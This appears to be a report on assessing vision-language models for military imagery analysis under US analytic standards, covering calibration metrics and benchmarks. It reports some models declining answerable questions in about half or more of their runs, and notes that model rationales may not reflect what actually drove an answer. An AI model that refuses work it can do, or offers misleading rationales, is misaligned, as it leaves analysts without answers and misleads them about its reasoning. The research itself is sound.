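Asking the model for its reasoning before its answer helps somewhat, because the answer can then depend on the reasoning, but the model can still draw on the whole image instead. Altering the image is a more direct check. If the analyst masks the axles and the model still answers "launcher" at 90 percent, but masking the pad changes the answer to "crane", a rationale that cited the axles rather than the pad was misleading.

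McMahon wants agencies to adopt principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of which is that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. A VLM's rationale doesn't automatically meet that standard. Human analysts don't always know why they reached a conclusion either, and ICD 203 only requires that the evidence and reasoning in the report support the judgment. A model's rationale can therefore be useful as an argument for someone to check against the image, but it is poor evidence that the model relied on the right features of the image.

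### When the model changes and the evidence does not

Under standard 7, a report must state whether its main judgments are new, consistent with earlier reports or different from them. If they have changed, the report should explain, without boilerplate, what new information or reasoning led to the change.

Suppose version 3.2 of the model identifies the vehicle as a launcher on Monday. The supplier releases version 3.3 on Wednesday, and on Thursday the new version labels a vehicle in the same spot "crane". A reader of both reports would reasonably conclude that the launcher had left, but the new version may simply distinguish launchers from cranes differently. The problem is worse in aggregate, because an agency that counts launchers across fifty garrisons every week could mistake a software update for a redeployment.

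The analyst can find out by running version 3.3 on Monday's image. If it also labels that vehicle a crane, the model has changed and the scene may not have. If it still labels Monday's vehicle a launcher and Thursday's a crane, the difference lies in the images, though it may be only the light or the viewing angle. Because a model's output can also vary between identical runs, the analyst should repeat each query a few times. These checks require the agency to have kept the old image and prompt, and comparing versions directly also requires access to the old version. That access may be a problem for NGA, which intends to rely on models that other organisations build.

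In ICD 505, ODNI requires agencies to test their AI for unexpected shifts in performance and to enter each model in a central registry. Agencies must also give the intelligence community's chief AI officer at least 30 days' notice of planned changes that could seriously affect another agency's work. ICD 505 doesn't require them to tell the readers of a report about such changes, so that duty falls to the analyst under standard 7.

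### Launcher, crane, fuel truck or decoy

Standard 4 calls for a systematic evaluation of alternative hypotheses, particularly when uncertainty is high or when an unlikely event would have serious consequences. A report should address matters such as each alternative's likelihood and assumptions, and identify indicators that would make it more or less likely. McMahon adds that an AI tool should be able to explain why it found an alternative weaker.

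An analyst could prompt a VLM to list every identification the image allows, with probabilities that sum to 100 percent, evidence on both sides and the observation that would best separate it from the others. An invented answer might look like this:

| Identification | Probability | For | Against | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launcher | 60% | Length, four axles, support trucks alongside | Netting hides the rear | A launch tube once the netting is off |
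| Crane | 20% | Same chassis | No boom over the cab | A boom or stabilising legs |
| Decoy | 12% | Unit has used decoys | Tyre tracks lead to it | A thermal image taken after it moves |
| Fuel truck | 5% | Similar length | Too many axles | Hatches along the top |
| Something else | 3% | – | – | A clearer image |

This list is much more useful than "missile launcher, 90%" because it gives the collection manager something to ask for and makes the possibility of a decoy hard to overlook. Each entry still needs checking, because a model asked for five possibilities will supply five whether or not the evidence supports them.

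An analyst might try to firm up the ranking by asking the model five times. If the model is right 74 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five answers would be right about 89 percent of the time. But all five come from the same model looking at the same picture. If it mistakes this particular crane for a launcher once, it will probably do so again. For *n* answers whose errors have correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent answers is

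$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Five answers with a correlation of 0.8 carry about as much information as 1.2 independent answers, so four of the five queries add almost nothing. Disagreement among the answers is informative because it shows that the identification is unstable, but agreement is much less informative. Rewording the prompt or asking the model to play a sceptic may lower the correlation, but every answer still depends on the same training data.

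Developers sometimes count such agreement as evidence. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses software faults in autonomous heavy vehicles. Several language-model "analysts" work in separate sessions with different techniques. Each must record at least one piece of counter-evidence for every hypothesis or state that it found none. This rule would suit standard 4 well. When the analysts arrive at the same cause, the ranking treats their agreement as corroboration, which is reasonable only to the extent that the sessions make different mistakes. ICD 206 encourages analysts to tell readers which sources are "meaningfully corroborative", and five answers from one VLM about one image would not qualify.

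### Experiments on competing hypotheses

Analysts have had a formal method for this kind of comparison for decades, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), associated with the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. The analyst draws a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and rates each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

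*Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example of how strange ACH's results can be. One hypothesis fits four pieces of evidence very well and conflicts strongly with the fifth, scoring 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2. Another hardly relates to the evidence and scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, yet ACH ranks it higher. ACH also has no step for base rates, so an analyst could fill in the whole matrix without asking how many launchers and cranes the army owns.

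Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them early in their careers. Half had just taken a course in ACH and had to use it, while the rest had not taken the course and could work as they liked. Everyone had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The task gave each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 percent) and how common each of twelve traits was in each tribe. If the traits are treated as independent, Bayes' theorem gives a best answer of 46 percent for the Conda, 31 for the Dengo, 15 for the Bango and 8 for the Acanda. Leaving out the population shares puts the Acanda, the smallest tribe, first at 36 percent.

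The ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average and the untrained group's by 21, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random guesses would have been off by 33. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) analysed the same experiment again in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* and found that 36 percent of the ACH group and 33 percent of the untrained group picked the right tribe. Only 12 percent of the ACH group had used the base rates, against 52 percent of the untrained group.

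Analysts who used ACH were much better at telling which traits were informative, but this did not lead to better answers. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with an objective measure, compared with 0.17 in the other group. Only five of the 25 ACH users followed the method's rule of counting inconsistent evidence alone, and nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix.

Because the experiment used one small puzzle that supplied all the hypotheses, it could not show whether ACH helps people think of the possibility that an object is a decoy, which may be its main value in imagery work. Dhami and colleagues expect ACH to do even worse on messy real problems, but they did not test that. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* also found no support for the claim that ACH improves probability judgments.

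A simple statistical correction worked better. The four tribes were mutually exclusive and covered every possibility, yet the probabilities that analysts gave them summed to 177 percent in the ACH group and 154 percent in the other. Mandel and colleagues moved each analyst's figures by the smallest amount that made them sum to 100, so that 20, 30, 40 and 30 became 15, 25, 35 and 25. This alone cut the average error by 35 percent. Averaging the corrected figures of all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61 percent. Averaging random numbers reduced error by a comparable amount, but only averaging the analysts' figures improved the ranking of the tribes. The same correction would work on a VLM's list of vehicles. The gain from averaging depends on people making different mistakes, though, and repeated answers from one model mostly share the same ones.

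### Tests with language models

No public experiment has tested whether ACH helps a VLM identify objects in military imagery. The closest evidence concerns language models working on text. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 988 cases from areas such as accident investigation and finance, with the conclusions removed, and asked for hypotheses worth investigating. In one condition, the models could choose from twelve structured techniques adapted from an intelligence textbook, including ACH. Another language model compared the results in pairs and rated each competitor on a scale like the one used for chess players.

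Access to the techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by nearly 60. For comparison, the best and worst models were more than 360 points apart without the techniques. A model's initial strength barely predicted whether it would gain. The techniques did harm partly by narrowing the list of candidate hypotheses. The ratings closely matched those of human experts, but they measured how good the hypotheses looked, not how often they were true. Models could choose among the techniques, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of ACH.

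Keeping a record of hypotheses may help more than generating many of them. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) describes a method that records hypotheses and evidence and asks the user questions. On 100 diagnosis cases it scored 79.2 out of 100, against 67.3 for the plain model, although the confidence intervals overlapped slightly. A technique that generated 21 hypotheses per case, more than twice as many, scored only 61.5. Some of the gain may come from the user's answers, and nobody can provide those for a satellite image of a garrison.

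*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) examines more closely where the reasoning fails. Seven models ran experiments on simulated organisms to find a hidden genetic fault. In 91 percent of the sessions where experiments could separate rival causes, the models came across a result that did so, but they named the right fault in only 30 percent of those sessions. The researchers then gave the models finished experimental records. When the prompt listed two rival causes and the result each predicted, the models chose correctly 88 to 100 percent of the time. When it listed the causes but left the predictions for them to work out, accuracy fell to 51–74 percent.

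The finding comes from older models tested on simulated genes, so it may not hold for vehicles under netting. But it suggests a simple change to the prompt, in which an agency could describe how a launcher, a crane and a fuel truck each look at the image's resolution and angle instead of relying on the VLM to infer this.

Decoys are harder because a good one looks like a launcher, so the right response to a single image may be that it can't distinguish the two. These models tended not to give that kind of response. When two causes predicted practically the same result, the models classed the evidence as inconclusive in only 30 to 53 percent of cases. They usually picked whichever prediction was numerically closer.

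It is also unclear whether any of this improves decisions. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on such tools, found no paper that measured whether AI-assisted intelligence made people's decisions faster, more accurate or better calibrated.

### Who owns AI-assisted analysis

McMahon argues that ODNI should amend ICD 203 to make clear who owns an analysis that AI helped to produce. Going beyond the known facts is the core of an analyst's job, and generative AI now does this too, so it may become difficult to tell the tool's suggestions from the analyst's own thinking. McMahon cites studies in which office workers let an AI tool's judgment replace their own. The amendment would require analysts using generative AI to "rely on their own, independent judgment" and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence.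 McMahon also proposes a standing working group on AI and the analytic standards, and an exercise in which experts imagine how AI could cause an intelligence failure.

McMahon concedes that Standard 1 of ICD 203 already requires analysts to describe their "methodologies", which is broad enough to include an AI tool, and that the objectivity requirement already obliges them to watch for outside influence on their reasoning. Both points support leaving the directive unchanged. But McMahon argues that analysts may not know that AI processed the material they rely on, and so can't disclose it.

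ICD 505, which ODNI issued seven months after McMahon's paper, strengthens the case against an amendment. Besides making personnel accountable, it requires agencies, where relevant, to design and deploy AI so that people can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206. Agencies must also notify recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. This addresses part of McMahon's concern about hidden AI. However, ICD 505 builds on a national security memorandum from October 2024, and a later administration could replace that policy without changing the analytic standards.

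The existing text now seems sufficient on ownership. McMahon's wording would also leave a gap in imagery work, because it covers only generative AI, and the object detectors that NGA uses most are not generative. Neither directive gives a detailed rule for describing a model's contribution. An analyst can meet the "methodologies" requirement by writing "AI-assisted image analysis", from which the reader learns almost nothing. A requirement to give the version, the prompt and the test record, as in the sample descriptor, would be more useful than another sentence about responsibility.

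### NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT" label

NGA's notice on machine-made products is the closest public equivalent to such a rule. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Whitworth said the notice includes a matrix showing whether a machine did the exploitation (reading the image) or the dissemination. Software fills in the details for each product.

If an analyst identified the launcher and software only sent the report out, the commander learns little from the label about the risk of a wrong identification. But if software read the image, a person may never have considered the crane or the decoy. Whitworth said the label lets commanders, the defence secretary and the president assess what they are reading and ask further questions. He added that in work such as targeting and warning, a model may need to be "humble enough" to accept a human check.

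NGA told Breaking Defense that it could not release an image of the template or the full text of the disclosures. The public description does not mention a model version, a likelihood, a test record or alternative identifications, though the actual label may include some of these. If they are missing, a commander who accepts Whitworth's invitation to ask questions would have to start with basic ones, such as how often the model is right about launchers.

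The label's scope is also uncertain. ICD 505 calls for notice when AI has "substantially influenced" the data, which would include a report by an analyst who accepted a VLM's launcher identification after a quick look. It is not publicly known whether NGA marks such reports as well as products made without human involvement.

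## Measured calibration of vision-language models

To know how often a model is right when it states 90% confidence, an analyst needs its test results. The public results come from benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. On some benchmarks, the best VLMs of 2026 state confidence within a few percentage points of their accuracy, which hardly any model did in 2025. Other models are still badly overconfident, and even a model with a good average can make confident mistakes. None of these benchmarks covers military imagery or tests object detectors.

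### Three ways to get a confidence figure

Testers can estimate a model's confidence by reading its token probabilities, asking it to state its confidence as a number, or asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, used the geometric mean instead, where *p* is the probability of each of the *L* tokens:

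$$\text{conf}=\Bigl(\prod_{j=1}^{L}p_j\Bigr)^{1/L}$$

If a model gives 0.62 to "missile" and then 0.98 to "launcher", the product is 0.61 and the geometric mean is 0.78. The geometric mean keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long, but here the second word's high probability hides some of the doubt about the first. Another version, P(True), asks the model whether its own answer is correct and uses the probability it assigns to "true". Both versions need token probabilities, and *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most companies that sell frontier models don't provide them.

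Verbalized confidence needs only a prompt, so it is the usual choice for testing commercial models. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites research in which the verbalized confidence of language models trained on human feedback could be more reliable than their token probabilities.

To measure agreement, a tester might ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its word choice. If seven of the ten answers are "missile launcher", the confidence is 70 percent. This takes ten times as much computation as a single answer, and someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing. A wrong answer can still score 100 percent, because a model tends to repeat the same mistake.

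### Expected calibration error

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), a tester sorts *n* answers into *M* groups by confidence, often ten groups that are each ten points wide. The tester takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group *B*, ignores its sign, and weights it by the group's share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

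Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence and gets 42 right, then gives another 40 at 65% confidence and gets 26 right. The first group is 70% accurate, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.25. The second group is 65% accurate, so it has no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.15.

All of the error is at 95% confidence, the level an analyst is most likely to act on, which can't be seen from the 0.15 alone. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports a related example from language models working on text. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had a respectable ECE of 0.12, but the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any one confidence group was 0.5 for GPT-5.2 and 0.75 for Gemini 3.1. At the highest confidence level, the gap was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. Someone who accepted only the most confident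 answers could have relied on GPT-5.2 much more than on Gemini 3.1, even though their ECEs were the same.

ECE can also duplicate what accuracy already measures. Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, tested eight VLMs on matching pictures to descriptions and found a rank correlation of −0.96 between ECE and accuracy. Models that state high confidence whether or not they are right will have a large gap between confidence and accuracy wherever they do badly, so a lower ECE for these models may mean only that the questions were easier.

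### Brier score and ranking

A model that always gives its average accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero, even though that confidence can't help an analyst tell right answers from wrong ones. Two other measures can detect this problem. One is the Brier score, which Friedman and colleagues used in their forecasting study. Here it is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, and lower is better.

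The other measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

The three invented models below each get 68 of 100 answers right. Model A is the one from the ECE example.

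| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% on 60 answers (42 right), 65% on 40 (26 right) | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| B | 68% on all 100 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| C | 96% on 50 answers (48 right), 40% on 50 (20 right) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.82 |

B and C both have a perfect ECE, but only C helps an analyst decide which answers to check. Reviewing C's 50 low-confidence answers would catch 30 of its 32 mistakes, while reviewing A's 40 lower-confidence answers would catch 14 of 32. B gives no basis for choosing which answers to review. B still has a better Brier score than A because each of A's 18 wrong answers at 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the total before averaging.

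Zhang, Zhu and colleagues got a result close to model B when they tested several models on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions about images such as charts and diagrams. Gemini 3.5 Flash's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.130 and an AUROC of 0.770. They then applied a statistical correction that replaces each stated confidence with the measured accuracy of its group. The ECE fell to 0.009, which is almost perfect calibration, but the AUROC fell to 0.518, which made the corrected figures nearly useless for picking out mistakes.

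### Frontier models in 2026

The newest results come from *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026), which gave twelve models decades of satellite data on 56 sites and tools for analysing it, then asked how the land had changed. Each answer came with a confidence figure. On the 226 questions that the data could settle, AUROC ranged from 0.63 for Qwen 3.7 Flash to 0.85 for GPT-6.1 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate model, was right in 89 percent of runs and had an AUROC of 0.79. GPT-6 Astra had 0.78. With an AUROC of 0.78 or 0.79, if you pair a right answer with a wrong one, the wrong one has the higher confidence roughly one time in five.

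The models also differed in how well their confidence tracked task difficulty. Questions that required mapping a change from the imagery were harder than those a formula could answer. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy was 13.5 points lower on the mapping questions and its confidence was 11 points lower, so it adjusted fairly well. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy was 25.7 points lower, but its confidence was only 3 points lower.

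However, *EarthRecord* is only partly a test of vision. The models mostly wrote code to process the raw data, and eleven of the twelve viewed less than one image per run on average. The figures therefore measure confidence in an analysis more than in what a picture shows.

MMMU-Pro is closer to ordinary visual question answering. For three models released in 2026, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement across ten samples:

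| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated | AUROC, stated | ECE, ten samples | AUROC, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 0.047 | 0.84 | 0.186 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 0.130 | 0.77 | 0.102 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 0.152 | 0.76 | 0.130 | 0.77 |

Claude and Qwen were equally accurate, but Qwen's stated confidence had three times the calibration error. For Claude, asking once worked better than sampling ten times and required fewer queries. For the other two models, sampling lowered the ECE a little and hardly changed the ranking. P(True) performed poorly on Qwen (AUROC 0.59), so access to token probabilities does not guarantee a better confidence estimate.

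Claude's Brier score was 0.142, better than the 0.197 it would have received by stating 73% confidence on every question. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model that was right 68% of the time, scored 0.243. It would have scored 0.218 if it had stated 68% confidence throughout.

In another test, calibration differed between two groups of models about four weeks apart. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) tested 19 VLMs on 198 portraits, shown one at a time. Each model judged whether the portrait was a real photograph or AI-generated and gave its confidence from 0 to 100. Most of the 14 models tested in June 2026 were overconfident. The worst, Llama 4 Maverick, averaged 87.5% confidence with 58.3% accuracy. Among the five July releases, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy,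 and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points.

The July models also ranked their answers better. GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.5 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, and GPT-5.6 Luna 12.4 points. For most June models the difference was under two points. The best Brier score improved from 0.098 to 0.070. (The paper also reports that models have not caught up with human "calibration", by which it means an even balance between calling pictures real and calling them fake. Fable 5 called 23 percent of the real photographs AI-generated.)

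A 0.1-point difference between two averages is weaker evidence of calibration than a low ECE, because overconfidence on some portraits can cancel underconfidence on others. Kim and colleagues also collected 3,738 one-sentence explanations from the models and found essentially no expressions of uncertainty, whereas 49 percent of the people who did the same task said they relied on feeling or intuition. An analyst who read only a model's explanation would not have known when its numerical confidence was low.

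*ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests stated confidence on text-based multiple-choice questions, found that calibration generally improved with model size and reasoning effort, but not always with newer releases. Each new version therefore needs its own test. Brier scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6, which tended to be underconfident, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

### Confidence when information is missing

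An important case for imagery analysts is an image that lacks the information needed to answer the question, such as one where netting covers the part of a vehicle that would identify it. *EarthRecord* included twelve questions about periods with too few clear observations to support a conclusion, and each model answered each question three times. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered "insufficient evidence" in all 36 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 35, and Gemini 3 Flash in 5.

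Models can also decline too often. On 41 answerable questions about what was on the ground, GPT-6 Astra and two GPT-6.1 models declined to answer in 46 to 67 percent of their runs, mostly without viewing an image. When they answered, they were right 85 to 98 percent of the time. Opus 5.5 consistently gave correct answers to nearly half of the questions that Astra always declined, so an analyst who took Astra's abstention to mean that the evidence was inadequate would often have been wrong.

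Wang and Rambow varied how much information a model was missing. The model had to pick the right image from 12 to 18 similar ones, such as dogs, baskets or abstract shapes, based on a description that people had used successfully. It received the full description, one uninformative detail, or nothing, and in the last two cases it had to ask questions. This task is closer than an exam question to telling one vehicle from others of the same general shape.

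The models became less confident when given less information, but not by enough to match their loss of accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 87.5 percent with a full description to 56.7 percent with none, and GPT-5.5's fell from 65.8 to 59.7 percent. Across the eight models, overconfidence was greatest when the description was partial or absent. The models rarely changed their choices, and the changes were not very reliable. In the six cases where GPT-5.4 changed its choice, it never chose the right image, yet its confidence rose by 11 points on average.

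### The 2025 baseline and the gap between images and text

The broadest study of VLMs' stated confidence covers models that companies have since replaced. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asked commercial and open models to reason step by step, answer, and give a confidence between 0 and 100%. The questions came from benchmarks on images, videos, facts and mathematics, and the study calculated ECE over ten confidence bins.

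On MMMU-Pro, OpenAI's o3 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.047, GPT-4.1 had 0.321 and Qwen2.5-VL 7B had 0.496. GPT-4.1 was right 65% of the time, so if it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was about 97%. o3 and its smaller sibling o4-mini, which use images within their reasoning, were the best calibrated overall. Xuan and colleagues could not establish why, because OpenAI has not published how the models work.

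Most 2026 models appear much better calibrated than that baseline. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen's ECE fell from 0.392 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 0.152 for Qwen3.5-397B, though the size of the improvement is uncertain because the two studies used different prompts. The best 2026 result, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, only matched o3's earlier ECE of 0.047.

The 2025 study also shows that models with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in calibration, despite the correlation Wang and Rambow found. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, o3 got 50.0 percent right and Qwen2.5-VL 72B got 49.9 percent, but their ECEs were 0.242 and 0.466. o3's ECE on MathVista was five times its ECE on MMMU-Pro, so its good calibration on one benchmark did not carry over to the other.

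The most relevant experiment for imagery work presented the same content as images and as text. For example, a mathematical function might appear as a graph or an equation, and a chess game as a picture of the board or written moves. Most models were worse calibrated on images. GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.216 on images and 0.131 on text, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B's was 0.467 and 0.284. The difference was largest in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an ECE of 0.353 on images and 0.008 on text. It read the graphs much less accurately than the equations but was often just as confident. o3 was an exception, with an ECE of 0.037 on images and 0.081 on text. Putting the whole question inside the image worsened both accuracy and calibration, even for o3.

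*Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) found a similar problem with video, based on the models' token probabilities for four answer options. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about equally overconfident whether the options were text or pictures, while a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model became more uncertain with pictures. Both models had low accuracy on the task, but only Qwen's uncertainty gave some indication of this.

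A model can have a good ECE without basing its confidence on what it saw in the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) examined two small Qwen3-VL models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, after extra training to improve their calibration. The training lowered their ECE, but their stated confidence still depended very little on the image description and reasoning they had just written, and least of all on the visual part. Such a model could learn that it is right about 70 percent of the time on a type of question and state that figure even for an image where it had misidentified the vehicle. Larger models may behave differently.

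### Compressed models and blurred images

A drone or satellite can't carry the computers that run a frontier model, so developers compress models by storing their numbers with less precision, or build very small ones. In March 2026 Erol compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to four bits per number, with SmolVLM2-500M, which is about a fifteenth of its size. Both models are now old. Each answered 2,000 questions about everyday photographs and captioned 2,000 more photographs. Erol measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

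Qwen's confidence on the questions averaged 0.999, but only 55.6 percent of its answers were correct. All 2,000 answers fell into the top confidence group, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the difference between average confidence and accuracy, 0.443. Any cutoff below 0.999 would accept nearly every wrong answer. On captions, Qwen's confidence was just as high, but 91 percent of the captions counted as correct, so its ECE dropped to 0.087 even though its confidence was no more informative.

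On captions, SmolVLM2 was underconfident rather than overconfident. Most of its confidence scores were between 0.37 and 0.63 although 92 percent of its captions counted as correct, so its ECE was 0.431. A confidence threshold suitable for one task would fail on the other. The scoring was lenient, however. A caption counted as correct if it shared one substantial word with the reference, so "A truck beside a crane" would pass for a picture of a truck beside a launcher. Long captions also accumulate improbable words, which lower the confidence score even when the content is not in doubt.

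Erol suggests that Qwen's 0.999 may partly reflect the very short answers, for which training has made one word overwhelmingly likely. The comparison can't show that compression caused the problem, because the two models also differ in size and design. It does show that a token probability near 1 can carry no information about whether an answer is right.

The study also mildly blurred 100 images that both models had originally got right. Both fell to 97 percent accuracy. An uncompressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 97 percent with and without the blur, so compression may make a model slightly more fragile, but three images out of 100 are too few to be sure. Erol measured only whether the answers changed, not whether the models became less confident, which an analyst with a hazy image would also want to know.

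### What benchmark questions show about imagery work

Benchmarks are useful for comparing models and for ruling some out. If one VLM is far more overconfident than another on the same questions, an agency has a reason to prefer the other. If a model's confidence score stays at 0.999 while nearly half its answers about ordinary photographs are wrong, the agency shouldn't use that score to decide which launcher identifications people review.

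Calibration figures from these benchmarks don't transfer to intelligence reports. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, so the model can find it by elimination. An image of a vehicle park comes with no such list, and a vehicle in it may be a decoy or a type the model has never seen. Most benchmark images are also clear views chosen because they contain the answer, and they show no one trying to deceive the viewer.

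Measured calibration also depends on the mix of cases. Real photographs carried half the weight in the portrait test. Fable 5 recognised every AI portrait but only 77 percent of the real ones, so if nine pictures in ten were real, its accuracy would fall from 89 to about 80 percent. If its average confidence stayed at about 83 percent, the same model would go from underconfident to slightly overconfident.

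A test record is also specific to the prompt used. Kim and colleagues repeated the portrait test with different labelled examples at the start of the prompt. Over six passes, the average model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the images, partly because of ordinary variation between runs. If an agency tests a model with one prompt but lets analysts write their own, it can't assume the measured calibration still applies.

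Benchmarks rarely contain enough relevant answers to support the terms in ICD 203. A score of 97 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 91 to 99 percent, which covers both "very likely" and "almost certain". Narrowing that range to about two points either side would take nearly 300 checked identifications made at the same confidence level, all from images like the ones the agency uses.

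## Tests on satellite, aerial and radar imagery

Researchers have tested VLMs on overhead images, including a large set of pictures of military sites. The best model on that set averaged 71 percent. In a separate test on civilian scenes, most models made statements that the image did not support in about half of their responses or more. These tests count right answers and hallucinations, so they don't measure whether models are less confident when they are wrong.

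### Why overhead images are difficult

VLMs are trained mostly on ground-level photographs, which show a truck from the side with its cab, wheels and markings visible. From above, the same truck is mostly a roof and a shadow, and it can point in any direction.

At half a metre per pixel, a launcher thirteen metres long and three metres wide covers only about 26 by 6 pixels. In a square image 10,000 pixels across, which shows five kilometres of ground on each side, the launcher takes up less than two millionths of the area. If the software shrinks that image to 1,000 pixels across before passing it to the model, the launcher is less than three pixels long.

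Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Clearly without Training*, describe two ways in which models fail on such images. The model may not find the object because its attention spreads over the whole scene, or it may attend to the right place but have too few pixels to tell what is there. In both cases it may answer with what its training text makes likely. In the vehicle park, a row of support trucks might lead it to report a launcher that it cannot make out. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an older model, on one set of real-world overhead images, it correctly answered 36 percent of the questions about position, 32 percent of those about colour and 16 percent of those about counts.

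Unfamiliar sensors add to the problem. Many satellites take panchromatic images, which record brightness but not colour, and radar images look even less like photographs. *RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model described a panchromatic image as a colour one, then reported ten buildings in a corner that contained farmland.

Military examples are scarce as well. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that much of the relevant imagery is proprietary and that the closest earlier dataset had only 300 hand-labelled images. There are larger public collections of military aircraft and vehicle images, but their labels are boxes around objects, which suit object detectors better than models that answer questions.

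Armies also try to mislead observers by hiding a launcher's identifying features under netting or reproducing them on decoys. A model that has learned to recognise launchers by their visible features would be especially easy to fool with a good decoy.

### Military sites

RRS-10K is a benchmark of 10,738 satellite images of military scenes in 24 countries. Several of its authors work at China's National University of Defense Technology. The images come from Google Earth and commercial suppliers such as Maxar, and show launch sites, training grounds, radar facilities, ports, barracks and airports. GPT-5.4 drafted questions and answers from experts' descriptions and open sources such as *Jane's Defence Weekly*, and people then reviewed them. Most questions offer four options, so guessing would get about a quarter of those right.

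Lai and colleagues tested 43 VLMs without any extra training. These are scores in percent for four of the strongest or best-known:

| Task | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-235B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tasks | 71 | 70 | 64 | 63 |
| Naming the exact type of site | 88 | 64 | 41 | 70 |
| Inferring what a site is used for | 67 | 49 | 40 | 41 |
| Counting objects | 59 | 56 | 59 | 37 |
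| Drawing a box around a described object | 0 | 0 | 50 | 26 |
| Relative position of two objects | 89 | 91 | 93 | 88 |
| Identifying changes between images | 87 | 89 | 94 | 86 |
| Answering when the image is noisy | 72 | 72 | 54 | 68 |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5.4 was the best of the 43 models at spotting changes, which is useful for noticing that a vehicle has left, but it named the exact type of site less than half the time. An agency would need to choose a model by its results on the intended task rather than by its overall score.

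Locating objects was the weakest skill. GPT-5.4 had the best result, at 50 percent, and most open models scored close to zero. Some of these low scores may come from models writing coordinates in a format the scoring didn't support, since a model that can count objects should be able to box at least a few. Still, the results matter for the proposal that a model should draw a box around each feature it mentions so that an analyst can check it, because the analyst will have to search the image anyway if the boxes are often in the wrong place.

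Some high scores are weak evidence that a model can interpret images. Phi-3-Vision, a small model that averaged 52 percent overall, scored 97 percent on a task that asks whether a site is civilian, military or dual-use. GPT-5.4 scored 30 percent. Because the benchmark consists of military scenes, a model could score very well on this task by nearly always answering "military", without examining the image.

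Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking shows a similar problem. It scored 99 percent on questions designed to tempt models into reporting facilities that weren't there, the best result of any model, but only 52 percent on ordinary questions about whether an object was present. A habit of answering "no" would produce this pattern, although the scores alone can't confirm it. A model with that habit would miss real launchers that an analyst needs it to report.

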